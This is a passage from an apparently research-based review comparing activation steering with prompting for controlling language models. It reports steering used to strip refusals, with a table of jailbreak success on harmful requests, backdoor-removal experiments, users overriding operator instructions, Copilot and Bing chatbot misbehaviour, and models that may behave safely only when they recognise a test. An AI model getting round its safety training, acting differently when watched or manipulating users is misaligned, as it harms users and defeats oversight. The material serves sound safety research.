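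The experiments steered prefixes of one and five tokens in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text. Retained ability was measured by accuracy on the maths problems for the two formatting tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for the others. Steering only a short prefix often kept much of the control that steering every token achieves, and it reduced accuracy less. In a closer study of refusals in OLMo 3 7B, longer steering added modestly more control but reduced accuracy further. The steering strengths in that study could lower the model's score by up to a fifth of its original value, so "preserving capability" is relative.

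A stronger edit can partly make up for editing fewer tokens. To imitate adding a vector at several tokens by editing only one, Zhu and Zhu multiply the vector's strength by the total attention those tokens receive, divided by the attention the edited token receives. If five tokens receive equal attention, the single edit has to be five times as strong. This approximately matches the attention head's output, but it doesn't always produce the best behaviour.

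Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models put mathematical answers in boxes by default, which a prompt asking for plain text has to override. If so, steering was most useful where the model interpreted the instruction correctly but tended not to follow it.

The effect of a one-token edit can persist because the edited token's keys and values stay in the cache, as a prompt's do. It can also persist because the edit changes the text, and a refusal is the natural continuation after the word "Sorry". The experiments don't separate these explanations. The formatting results are more surprising, because the edit still influenced how the models presented the answer after they had worked through the problem.

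### Long conversations

The same persistence can cause trouble when steering continues across replies. *FlowKV* (2025) describes how the key-value cache in a chat normally carries over and grows with each question and reply. If an operator adds a vector to every token the model writes, each reply leaves edited keys and values in the cache. A token in the tenth reply then receives the vector directly and also attends to thousands of earlier tokens that received it. A system prompt has the opposite problem, since it occurs once and has to compete for attention with a growing conversation.

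Suppose, for illustration, that the system prompt has 50 tokens, each question 30 and each reply 300, and that the model spreads its attention evenly (in reality it doesn't). When the model begins its second reply, 73% of its attention goes to text it wrote itself. By the twentieth reply, this share is 90%. The system prompt's share falls from 63% at the first reply to less than 1% at the twentieth.

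Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B using five AxBench concepts. They counted the replies that were fluent and expressed the concept.

| Method | First reply | Twentieth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Their own vector | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT (shifts and rescales each coordinate) | 52% | 37% |
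| Difference in means | 36% | 10% |

Their vector starts as the difference between the average activation for one concept and the average across many concepts. They then keep only the directions in which examples of that concept stand out more than examples of the others, which removes much of the incidental topic and style.

The methods failed in ways that fit the account of the cache, with the steering becoming too strong and the prompt too weak. Difference-in-means steering ended in repetition loops. With the new vector, the share of replies expressing the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the overall decline must have come from lost fluency. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but the concept faded.

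That doesn't prove the cache was responsible, because Xenos and colleagues report no run with the edited keys and values removed. The earlier replies were also in the context as text, and models tend to continue repetitive text. Their own vector left edits in the same cache and held up much better, so accumulation does less harm when the vector contains little besides the concept. The win over the system prompt covers only one model and five concepts, and the count ignored whether a reply answered the question. In single replies on AxBench, where relevance does count, prompting beat their vector on all three models they tested.

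Repetition is hard to measure because a longer conversation history contains more text to repeat. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) therefore also tracks reused sentences and phrases in unsteered conversations, to isolate the repetition caused by steering.

An operator could discard the cache after each turn and process the conversation again without the vector. This removes the edited keys and values but not the text they helped produce, and it loses the time the cache saves. Prefix steering would leave far fewer edits in the cache, although Zhu and Zhu defer longer generations to future work. They also cite a method by Diancheng Kang and colleagues, *Prompt-Activation Duality*, which follows the contributions a prompt makes through attention.

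### Examples and steering as influences on one belief

The work so far compares activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare effects on behaviour, and they treat worked examples and steering as two influences on a single quantity. This is the model's "belief" that a certain concept applies, such as a narcissistic persona. In Bayesian terms, each example is evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, meaning how likely the concept was before any evidence. With p for the probability of an answer that fits the persona, N for the number of examples and α for the steering coefficient, their equation is

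log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the model's starting inclination, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ is the weight of the examples. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example counts for less than the one before. (The paper uses slightly different symbols.)

With the invented values b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the examples alone bring p to one half when √N = 4, which means 16 examples. With one unit of steering, the examples only have to contribute 2, so 4 are enough. With one unit in the opposite direction, 36 are needed. The table gives p for some combinations.

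| Examples | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The same unit of steering adds 10 percentage points when the prompt has no examples and 38 when it has four. This is why a small change to the prompt or the steering coefficient can suddenly flip a model's behaviour, even though the effects of prompting and steering add up on the log scale. This also matters for safety, because a harmful prompt that fails by a wide margin on its own might succeed with mild steering.

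Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The model saw up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona, then had to say whether a statement was something it would say. The researchers steered the model with difference-in-means vectors at various strengths, fitted the four constants, and predicted the results at strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. The equation also predicted the number of examples at which the persona takes over, with a correlation of 0.97.

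The fit is very good, but it doesn't show that the model holds beliefs in any richer sense, because any theory in which the two influences add on the log scale would predict the same curves. The test used yes-or-no answers averaged over many questions, and the equation fails when the coefficient gets too large. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also found that vectors computed from prompts with several examples were weaker than vectors of equal length computed from a single question. They can't yet explain this, since more examples might be expected to store more evidence.

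### A rival or a compressed prompt

For one short instruction, steering looks more like a compressed prompt than an alternative to prompting. PSR is trained on cases where a prompt worked, and it matches the prompt more closely than a paraphrase does. But it loses details such as how many sections to write. The ICML 2026 summary of *Steer Like the LLM* says that PSR handles single instructions and is "not yet a drop-in replacement for prompting". Nobody in this line of work has compressed a full system prompt with its exceptions, facts and examples, and Zhu and Zhu's analysis suggests that each added token makes an exact match harder to maintain.

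On IFEval, steering added a lot to a prompt that already gave the same instruction, which we might not expect if steering were only a compressed prompt. Combining the prompt with single-layer PSR raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B, although the answers became less coherent, noticeably so on Mistral-7B. The belief equation allows for this because it adds the two influences together. An operator whose prompt already works therefore gains little from replacing it with a vector, apart from context space, but gains more from adding a vector when the model follows the prompt only some of the time. Whether steering can also produce activations that no prompt would is a separate question.

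## How reliable each method is and what it damages

A steering vector that makes a model's answers friendlier on average can still make some of them less friendly. It can also make answers repetitive or wrong. An operator therefore needs to know whether the average output moves in the right direction, whether each output does, and what else changes. Operators can learn little about individual outputs from benchmark scores, because the scores are averages.

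### Reversed effects on single inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that many behaviours were hard to steer with difference-in-means vectors at any layer or strength. For some behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) summarised the results this way in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*.

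Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often such reversals happen. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, and 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour in question. For each question they computed

m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

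The scores are the model's raw scores before the softmax, and a higher m means the behaviour is more likely. Steering raised m on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the easiest behaviours to 50% for the hardest, where the vector was as likely to push a given answer away from the behaviour as towards it. The average change can be positive even when steering often has the opposite of the intended effect. For example, if a vector raises m by 2 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is +1.

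A reversal doesn't always change the answer. With two options, the first answer has a 95% chance when m = 3 and still has a 92% chance if m drops to 2.5. The same drop from 0.2 to −0.3 lowers the chance from 55% to 43%, which makes the second answer more likely. The figure of one third therefore overstates how many answers steering spoils, but an operator can't tell beforehand which inputs steering will affect badly.

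The researchers also tried seven formats for the texts that produce the vector. The texts could end with the answer already filled in, begin with an instruction, include five worked examples, or combine these. All seven formats worked on average, and none clearly did better than the others, but the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this ambiguity is fundamental, because many different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. A vector that works is therefore weak evidence that someone has found the model's own representation of the trait.

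### What predicts success

The format of the texts hardly mattered, so Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the behaviours themselves. Each pair of contrasting texts gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering worked better, and had the opposite effect less often, when the individual differences pointed in roughly the same direction as their average.

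Two invented behaviours, with two pairs of texts each, show why this matters:

| | Difference in pair 1 | Difference in pair 2 | Steering vector | Cosine similarity of each pair to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (1, 0.2) | (1, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.98 |
| Behaviour B | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 0.45 |

Behaviours A and B have the same steering vector. It describes each of A's pairs well, but for B it is a compromise between two very different changes, so adding it to a new activation may do little of either. Steering was also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour were far apart along the vector relative to the spread within each group, and less reliable when the two groups overlapped.

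Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours, they found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked (correlation −0.045). But they measured the size of the gap between the two groups without comparing it with the spread. Behaviours A and B have gaps of the same size, so they would score the same on that measure. The two experiments also used different models and scored success differently. Most likely, agreement among the examples predicts how well a vector will steer, and the vector's length does not.

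An operator can check this agreement before deployment, since the check requires only the activations already collected for the vector. A small trial on real inputs is also informative. *A Sober Look* notes that vectors that work on inputs like their training examples tend to work on other inputs too. Neither check identifies which inputs will reverse the effect.

### The same method on other models

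Most papers on steering report results for a handful of models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, DoLa, is not activation steering in the strict sense, because it leaves the activations alone and changes the final probabilities. It applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's activation to see which tokens the model would have favoured at that point, then scores each plausible token by

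log(probability at the last layer / probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose a popular misconception has a probability of 0.2 at an earlier layer and 0.4 at the final layer, while the true answer rises from 0.05 to 0.3. The misconception's probability has doubled and the true answer's has grown sixfold, so DoLa picks the true answer. DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers.

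The original DoLa study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, choosing the best settings for each. Accuracy on questions with one correct answer rose for two models, stayed the same for five and fell for three. It rose from 26% to 32% on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama but fell from 44% to 39% on Qwen 2 72B. They also found a scoring error in the original study, which had reported that the first Llama model's score rose from 0.41 to 0.64 on a version of the test with several correct answers. With the error corrected, the score rose to 0.52, about half the reported gain.

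They attribute this to correct and incorrect answers becoming likely at the same layer. Before that layer, both have probabilities close to zero, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one does little to distinguish them.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples into a vector so the model can perform a task, such as translating a word, without examples in the prompt. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, and the operator adds it to the activation. A task vector is the activation produced by a prompt with examples, and the operator substitutes it for the model's own activation. The researchers tested both methods on 11 tasks across the 36 models and searched every layer for the best place to intervene. Results varied widely, and several model families showed no improvement or got worse.

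Success can also depend on the task. *A Sober Look* describes an experiment in which function vectors did well on tasks such as translation, but when they were used to change a text's sentiment, they moved it away from the target. A published success is therefore only a reason to try a vector on one's own model and task.

### Fifty behaviours and the inverted U

Bas and Novak asked which behaviours suit steering. They built difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviours from 200 examples each and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. For comparison, they used a simple prompt, "You are [description]", followed by the question.

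As the steering coefficient rose, the target trait strengthened, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients. The trait probably weakened because text that has become repetitive no longer expresses a personality. An operator who sees too little of a trait can't assume that a higher coefficient will help, because the current one may already be past the peak.

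With a vector for a vegan persona, small sets of examples gave the best results at low coefficients, whereas larger sets allowed higher coefficients, and so stronger steering, before quality collapsed. This fits the idea that averaging removes noise, because a large coefficient multiplies any noise left in the vector.

These are the average trait scores for four types of behaviour:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
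|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Unwanted traits, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. For example, a vector may make the text sound as if a scientist wrote it without including facts about Marie Curie's life. For formatting, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

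The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. In the experiment with different coefficients, stock characters and formatting reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. Public figures did worst in both experiments. The paper also gives two different names for the Llama model that produced the prompted answers. All the vectors acted at a single layer, which may not suit every behaviour.

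Steering had severe side effects. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted answers averaged about 88 and 80. But these averages cover all the trials, which probably include steering coefficients that no operator would choose, and prompting has no such setting to get wrong. So although the averages are a fair warning about careless steering, they are a poor estimate of how much damage careful steering does.

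Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, so anyone who adds a vector for another purpose should repeat the safety tests with the vector in place.

### One vector, four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University showed that a vector isn't guaranteed to have one effect that grows and then breaks down, even though the inverted U suggests this. Hewitt tested two ideas that Chris Olah of Anthropic had included in the hypothesis that models represent features as directions. One is that the length of a vector along a feature's direction represents the feature's intensity. The other is that adding two features' vectors represents the presence of both.

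In Hewitt's first experiment, a single vector steered a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the vector's coefficient. Each of the four coefficients produced one task and not the other three. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

A small calculation shows how a network can do this. The MLP blocks in a transformer contain units that stay off until their input passes a threshold. Take three such units that read the same number x, the amount of steering along one direction, and combine them:

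response = max(0, x − 1) − 2 × max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

The response is 0 at x = 1, 1 at x = 2, and 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 at x = 4, so it occurs only when the steering strength is near 2. Another group of units with higher thresholds could respond only near 5 and have a different effect. A unit can also respond only when two vectors are combined. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 3) stays off when only one vector is present, setting either x or y to 2, but switches on when both are present.

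Hewitt deliberately searched for vectors with these properties, using gradient descent. One could object that a more natural vector, such as a difference in means or a sparse autoencoder feature, would behave better. He replies that he sees no reason to call those more natural, that trained vectors generally steer better, and that anyone who relies on a distinction between natural and unnatural vectors should define it. He also accepts that some directions may be linear, at least in some contexts.

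His experiments prove that the problem can occur but don't show how often it occurs with vectors not designed to cause it. Ordinary vectors often behave well over a moderate range of coefficients. In an experiment on summaries, described below, a sentiment vector for Llama 8B made the text steadily more positive as its coefficient rose from −5 to 5.

An operator should still test the exact coefficient that users will encounter. If a vector works at 2 and at 4, it will probably work at 3, but only a test can confirm it. If customers can adjust the strength freely with a slider, or if the method varies it from token to token, the operator should test the whole range.

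Combinations of vectors are harder to test. An operator could check ten vectors one at a time if their effects added up, but if they might not, there are 45 pairs to check, and 1,024 combinations if each vector is either on or off. Turner's estimate of nearly ten million configurations from ten vectors assumed that the vectors don't interfere. Without that assumption, any of those configurations could be useful or could go wrong.

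### Prompts under the same test

Prompts have reliability problems too, but the comparisons above count reversed effects only for steering. An instruction could also have the opposite effect on some inputs, and an average would hide those cases.

A prompt's effect can vary with its wording and with updates to the model. Heyman and Vandeputte found that paraphrasing an instruction produces different activations, although the answers may not differ much. An update to Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same worked examples far more effective, but an operator who depends on someone else's model has no guarantee that the next update will also help.

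Instructions can also lose their effect over a conversation, as the system prompt did in the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues. Something similar may have happened in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot grew stranger over a two-hour conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose and eventually encouraged him to leave his wife, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts. This single case can't establish that the conversation's length was the cause, since Roose's own messages also influenced the replies.

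User text can conflict with the operator's instructions. In February 2024 a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and the legal duty to worship it, and asked whether they could still call it Copilot. Copilot had no such name, but it accepted the premise and demanded obedience. Microsoft blocked the trick within days. Such tricks are possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the user's messages in the same form, as tokens in one context. Models learn during early training to infer from a text what kind of character is writing it, and a user's message can supply misleading evidence.

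Steering has an advantage when users try to override the prompt, as in the RePS experiments. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* cites work in which steering withstood attacks that defeated prompting and fine-tuning methods.

The methods also tend to fail differently. When a prompt fails, the model usually writes a fluent answer that ignores the instruction. Steering that is too strong can produce broken text, which looks worse but is easier for software to catch. Steering can also produce fluent text with false statements, which are hard to catch automatically.

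### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Researchers have often measured the side effects of steering with multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark them. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues warned that such benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. They were trying to use steering to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger. They worked with 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

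The main steering direction tested was no better than random directions at disabling the backdoor. Any steering experiment should include this comparison, because if a random vector of the same size changes behaviour just as much, the chosen direction isn't responsible for the effect. A direction built from the trigger did better, but somebody looking for a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering vector disabled the backdoor across a model family without breaking the models.

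A multiple-choice test can miss such damage because each answer usually depends on one token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering adds a 1% chance at every token that the text goes off course and doesn't recover. Only 1% of one-token answers would be harmed, so test accuracy would barely change, but about 95% of 300-token answers would go off course (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Steering has caused substantial damage in tests with written answers. *A Sober Look* cites an experiment in which steering sometimes lowered the quality of answers to complex questions as much as halving the model's training compute would. It also cites an evaluation with open-ended text in which difference-in-means vectors had weaker effects than earlier studies had reported. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make steering look safer and more effective than it is.

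### What steering did to summaries

The most informative comparison for ordinary use tests summaries, because operators want them and they can be checked against a source text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, had 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They tried to control each summary's topical focus, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

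For each property, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from 100 pairs of texts and applied it at strengths between −5 and 5. They compared this with prompting, which added an instruction to the summary request, such as to use simple language or emphasise optimistic viewpoints. Most settings used 250 articles. Programs scored each summary for the target property, fluency, repetitiveness and similarity to a reference summary.

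Steering controlled topic, sentiment and readability on all three kinds of text. The models' safety training prevented toxic summaries until the steering was strong enough to ruin the text. The vectors mostly did not change other properties, although the toxicity vector also made the sentiment more negative.

Quality declined in two stages as the steering strength increased. First, the models began to add false details that suited the vector. A vector for positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the article, and a negative one sometimes added bad news. At higher strengths, the text turned into repeated words associated with the vector. Sentiment vectors led to more false details than readability vectors did, plausibly because a writer can simplify an article without changing its events, but it is difficult to make a report of a disaster cheerful without changing its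 content.

When Llama 8B was steered for sentiment, similarity to the reference summaries held steady at steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell outside that range. Across the models, strengths beyond 2 in either direction did serious damage. Larger models withstood strong steering better.

Prompts had almost no effect on quality. Whether they gave weaker control depended on the model. Steering was generally stronger in small models, while in larger ones the two were about equal, because prompting gained more from size. The results for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, on news articles show how the comparison depends on the coefficient:

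| Setting | Topic focus | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 6.69 |
| Steering, −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 6.52 |
| Prompt against the property | 0.13 | −0.30 | 7.19 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | 0.14 | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| Prompt for the property | 0.16 | 0.27 | 5.00 |
| Steering, 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
| Steering, 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 5.40 |

(For readability, the property is simple language, so a lower number means more success.)

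At a strength of 1, steering and the prompt had similar effects in most cases, but steering reduced topic focus more, and the prompt was better at making the language more complex. Steering clearly outperformed the prompt on topic and sentiment only at a strength of 2, which is close to where the damage becomes serious. Doubling the strength also made the text slightly harder to read again, which fits the inverted U.

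In a rough comparison of single outputs from the same data, strong steering was the most consistent method. Sentiment scores varied between summaries by about 0.4 with the encouraging prompt, 0.5 with steering at 1, and 0.1 with steering at 2. If these are standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve, which they can do only approximately on a bounded scale, then about a quarter of the prompted summaries were still negative, compared with about a third with steering at 1 and close to zero with steering at 2.

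That consistency isn't necessarily good, because much news is bad and a faithful summary of it should sound negative even when the reader has asked for optimism. Some of the variation under the prompt may come from the model matching the tone of the article. A score of 0.79 on almost every article suggests that the article has little effect on the summary's tone.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian also tried switching the vector off for any token whose activation already lay further in the wanted direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened control. They scored the output with automatic measures of similarity, which are poor at detecting invented facts. They also chose the layers by rule of thumb rather than by search, so a better layer might have allowed more control for the same damage.

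### Using a prompt and a vector together

Combining steering and prompting gave the strongest control in the summarisation experiments. On Gemma 12B, an instruction plus a sentiment vector at strength 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to reach the same level. Since the damage comes mainly from high strengths, an operator can limit it by adding a prompt and keeping the vector weak.

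At equal steering strength, however, combining steering with a prompt can do more harm than steering alone. For topic focus in one of the Qwen models, adding the prompt further reduced similarity to the reference summaries, especially at strengths above 1. But the methods should be compared at strengths that give equal control. To reach a given sentiment, the combination needs a third of the coefficient that steering alone needs, which is why Braun and colleagues found it the best compromise at moderate strengths. Its advantage shrank as the coefficient grew.

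One of their sample summaries shows two problems that can appear even at moderate strength. They asked Llama-3.2-3B for complex language and added the matching readability vector at a strength of 1. The article reported a warning that the United States was days from causing a global economic disaster unless it raised its debt limit. The steered summary begins by stating as fact that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity". It also repeats itself, using "precipitating" twice, then "precipitate", then "precipitous". The version in simple language kept the warning closer to its original meaning.

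In the experiments with PSR and with Goodfire's automatic tool, a vector also strengthened a prompt's effect but made the output somewhat less coherent. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues derived vectors from the difference between inputs with and without an instruction, and used them to make four models follow requirements about format, length and particular words more closely.

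Combining a prompt with a steering vector is most useful when the prompt already works some of the time and a weak vector can correct the remaining failures. If the prompt works nearly every time, the vector adds a risk of invented facts for very little gain. An operator can tell which case applies by running the prompt alone on a few hundred real inputs and reading the failures.

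## Whether steering reaches behaviour that prompts cannot, and whether larger models resist it

The case for steering would be much stronger if it could produce behaviour that no prompt can, as Turner and colleagues hoped in 2023. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) address part of that hope mathematically in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, when a steering vector changes a model's activations, almost certainly no text could have produced the same activations without the vector.

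### Why no prompt reproduces a steered activation

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limited context window, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Activations are lists of numbers that can vary continuously. Prompts can therefore produce only separate points in the space of possible activations, and no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered activation that falls between those points.

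That sounds very unlikely, but steering vectors aren't random. Researchers usually compute them from the same model's activations, which can build in a match. With a single pair of prompts and a coefficient of 1, for example,

h("Hate") + (h("Love") − h("Hate")) = h("Love")

which is exactly the activation that the prompt "Love" produces. The proof for difference-in-means vectors excludes such cases by assuming at least two examples on each side, some variation in their length, and no position where every example on one side has the same token. (Chat software usually begins every prompt with the same marker, which breaks the last condition as worded, though the proof could probably do without it.) Mishra and colleagues also assume that the model started from random weights, that its training took a finite number of steps, that its arithmetic is exact, and that its computations are *real-analytic*,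 a strong form of smoothness.

Take a prompt s that someone steers and another prompt s′ that might match it, and define

g = ‖activation from s′ − steered activation from s‖²

The argument then has five steps:

1. The two activations match only if g is zero.
2. g is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, because both activations and the steering vector are.
3. For every pair of prompts, some choice of weights makes g larger than zero. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights by hand.
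4. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero almost nowhere. For example, x² − 2 is zero at only two points, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being either. Random weights therefore have a zero probability of producing a match, and an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends this to trained weights.
5. The probability is zero for each candidate prompt, so it is also zero for all of them together.

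Another theorem shows that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next token with the same vector.

### Different activations, similar behaviour

The theorem is about whether activations match exactly, but behaviour can be similar without an exact match. Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. That includes "Answer politely" and "Please answer politely", which can still lead to the same reply. A difference in activations therefore can't prove a difference in behaviour, and the statement in one of the paper's diagram captions that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" goes too far.

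A prompt might also come very close to a steered activation without matching it, a possibility Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Their proof doesn't cover the rounding in real computers, although they saw the same pattern in a Llama model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

Their experiments do test for close matches, in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests and another that gives it an evil persona, with ten test prompts for each. The search algorithm SipIt tried every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn, looking for one that gave the recorded activation. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token instead, it mostly rebuilt the original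 prompt, which leads to the unsteered answer.

This search considered only prompts of the original length, whereas people who want to change a model's behaviour usually add text. In a second experiment, the researchers put up to 64 examples of compliant answers before a harmful request. With 32 or more, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In another trial, the researchers put a steered answer in the prompt and told the model to copy it. The model reproduced the answer word for word, again with different activations. Copying doesn't elicit new behaviour, but this trial shows that a model can produce the same text with different activations.

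The paper's most useful comparison for practical purposes is between steering and a simple text-only trick for getting round refusals. The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that some of the models answered without a standard refusal phrase. (This is a generous measure of success, since it includes evasive and useless answers.)

| Model | Plain request | Text-only trick | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
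| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

For most of these models, text achieved nearly as much as steering. The exception was the last model, which had been trained to stay safe even when its activations are disturbed. That training completely stopped the text-only method but hardly affected steering. Compared with the theorem, this is better evidence that steering can reach behaviour that prompts cannot, but it rules out only one text-based method, and a more skilful prompt might succeed.

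Mishra and colleagues conclude that safety testers should report vulnerability to steering and vulnerability to prompts separately. This is good advice whether or not one accepts the theorem, because if steering breaks a model's safety training, anyone who can run the model's weights may be able to break it that way, but a customer who can only send text may not.

### Keeping a rule when the user objects

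Wu and colleagues tested whether it matters that users can argue with a written instruction but not with a steering vector. They used RePS vectors to keep a concept out of a model's answers. They scored the answers as in AxBench, but gave points for leaving the concept out, so a fluent and relevant answer without the concept scores 2.

They ran one test with requests that invited the concept but didn't challenge the instruction to avoid it. In another test, users explicitly tried to override the instruction. These are the scores for the two Gemma-3 models:

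| Test | Method | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to override | Prompt | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| No attempt to override | RePS vector | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| User tries to override | Prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| User tries to override | Prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| User tries to override | RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

(The tests used different concepts, so the scores are comparable only within each test. The second used 20 rules that a program can check.)

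Prompting scored higher than steering except when users tried to override the operator's instructions, where steering scored at least twice as high. Wu and colleagues suggest that prompts did worse on the larger model because a model that follows instructions well also follows the user's instruction to ignore the operator. On most other tasks, better instruction-following puts prompting ahead.

Steering did not outperform prompting under every kind of pressure. In a further test on the 12B model, the vector clearly beat a prompt placed before the user's message but only equalled one placed after it. However, the model was prone to revealing the contents of the prompt placed after the message.

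A score of 0.870 out of 2 is too low for an operator to rely on the vector alone. The users' attempts were also designed to get around a written instruction, and someone who knew about the vector might find a better way to defeat it. For rules this simple, an operator could run the checking program on each answer and have the model try again if the answer fails. A vector would be more useful for a rule that no program can check, such as never flattering the user, but these results don't include such a rule.

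### Models that suspect a test

Safety testers also use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that in February 2026 the outside evaluator Apollo saw little deception from Claude Opus 4.6, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests.

Mishra and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses when Anthropic ran standard safety tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. This suggests that the good results depended partly on the model recognising the test. But steering can weaken safety training directly, so this inference requires a comparison with the effect of steering with random vectors of the same size.

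*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studies this kind of steering in open models, using a method from Hua and colleagues (2025). The method uses 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains a statement such as "You are talking to a real user:", and the other contains one such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two.

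Instead of steering, a tester could put the sentence this vector came from, "You are talking to a real user", before each question. Heidari and colleagues did not set out to compare the two methods, so their results can't show that steering does anything here that the sentence wouldn't. A model might disbelieve the sentence, but the vector might also represent only the *claim* that the user is real, which the model could disbelieve just as easily.

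Heidari and colleagues first checked whether the direction distinguishes ordinary conversations from test questions. In each of six models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, it did so better than chance in at least one layer. They then steered four of the models on 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, adding or subtracting the direction at strengths of up to one average activation length. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 (no sign of test awareness) to 3 (behaviour that changed because of the test).

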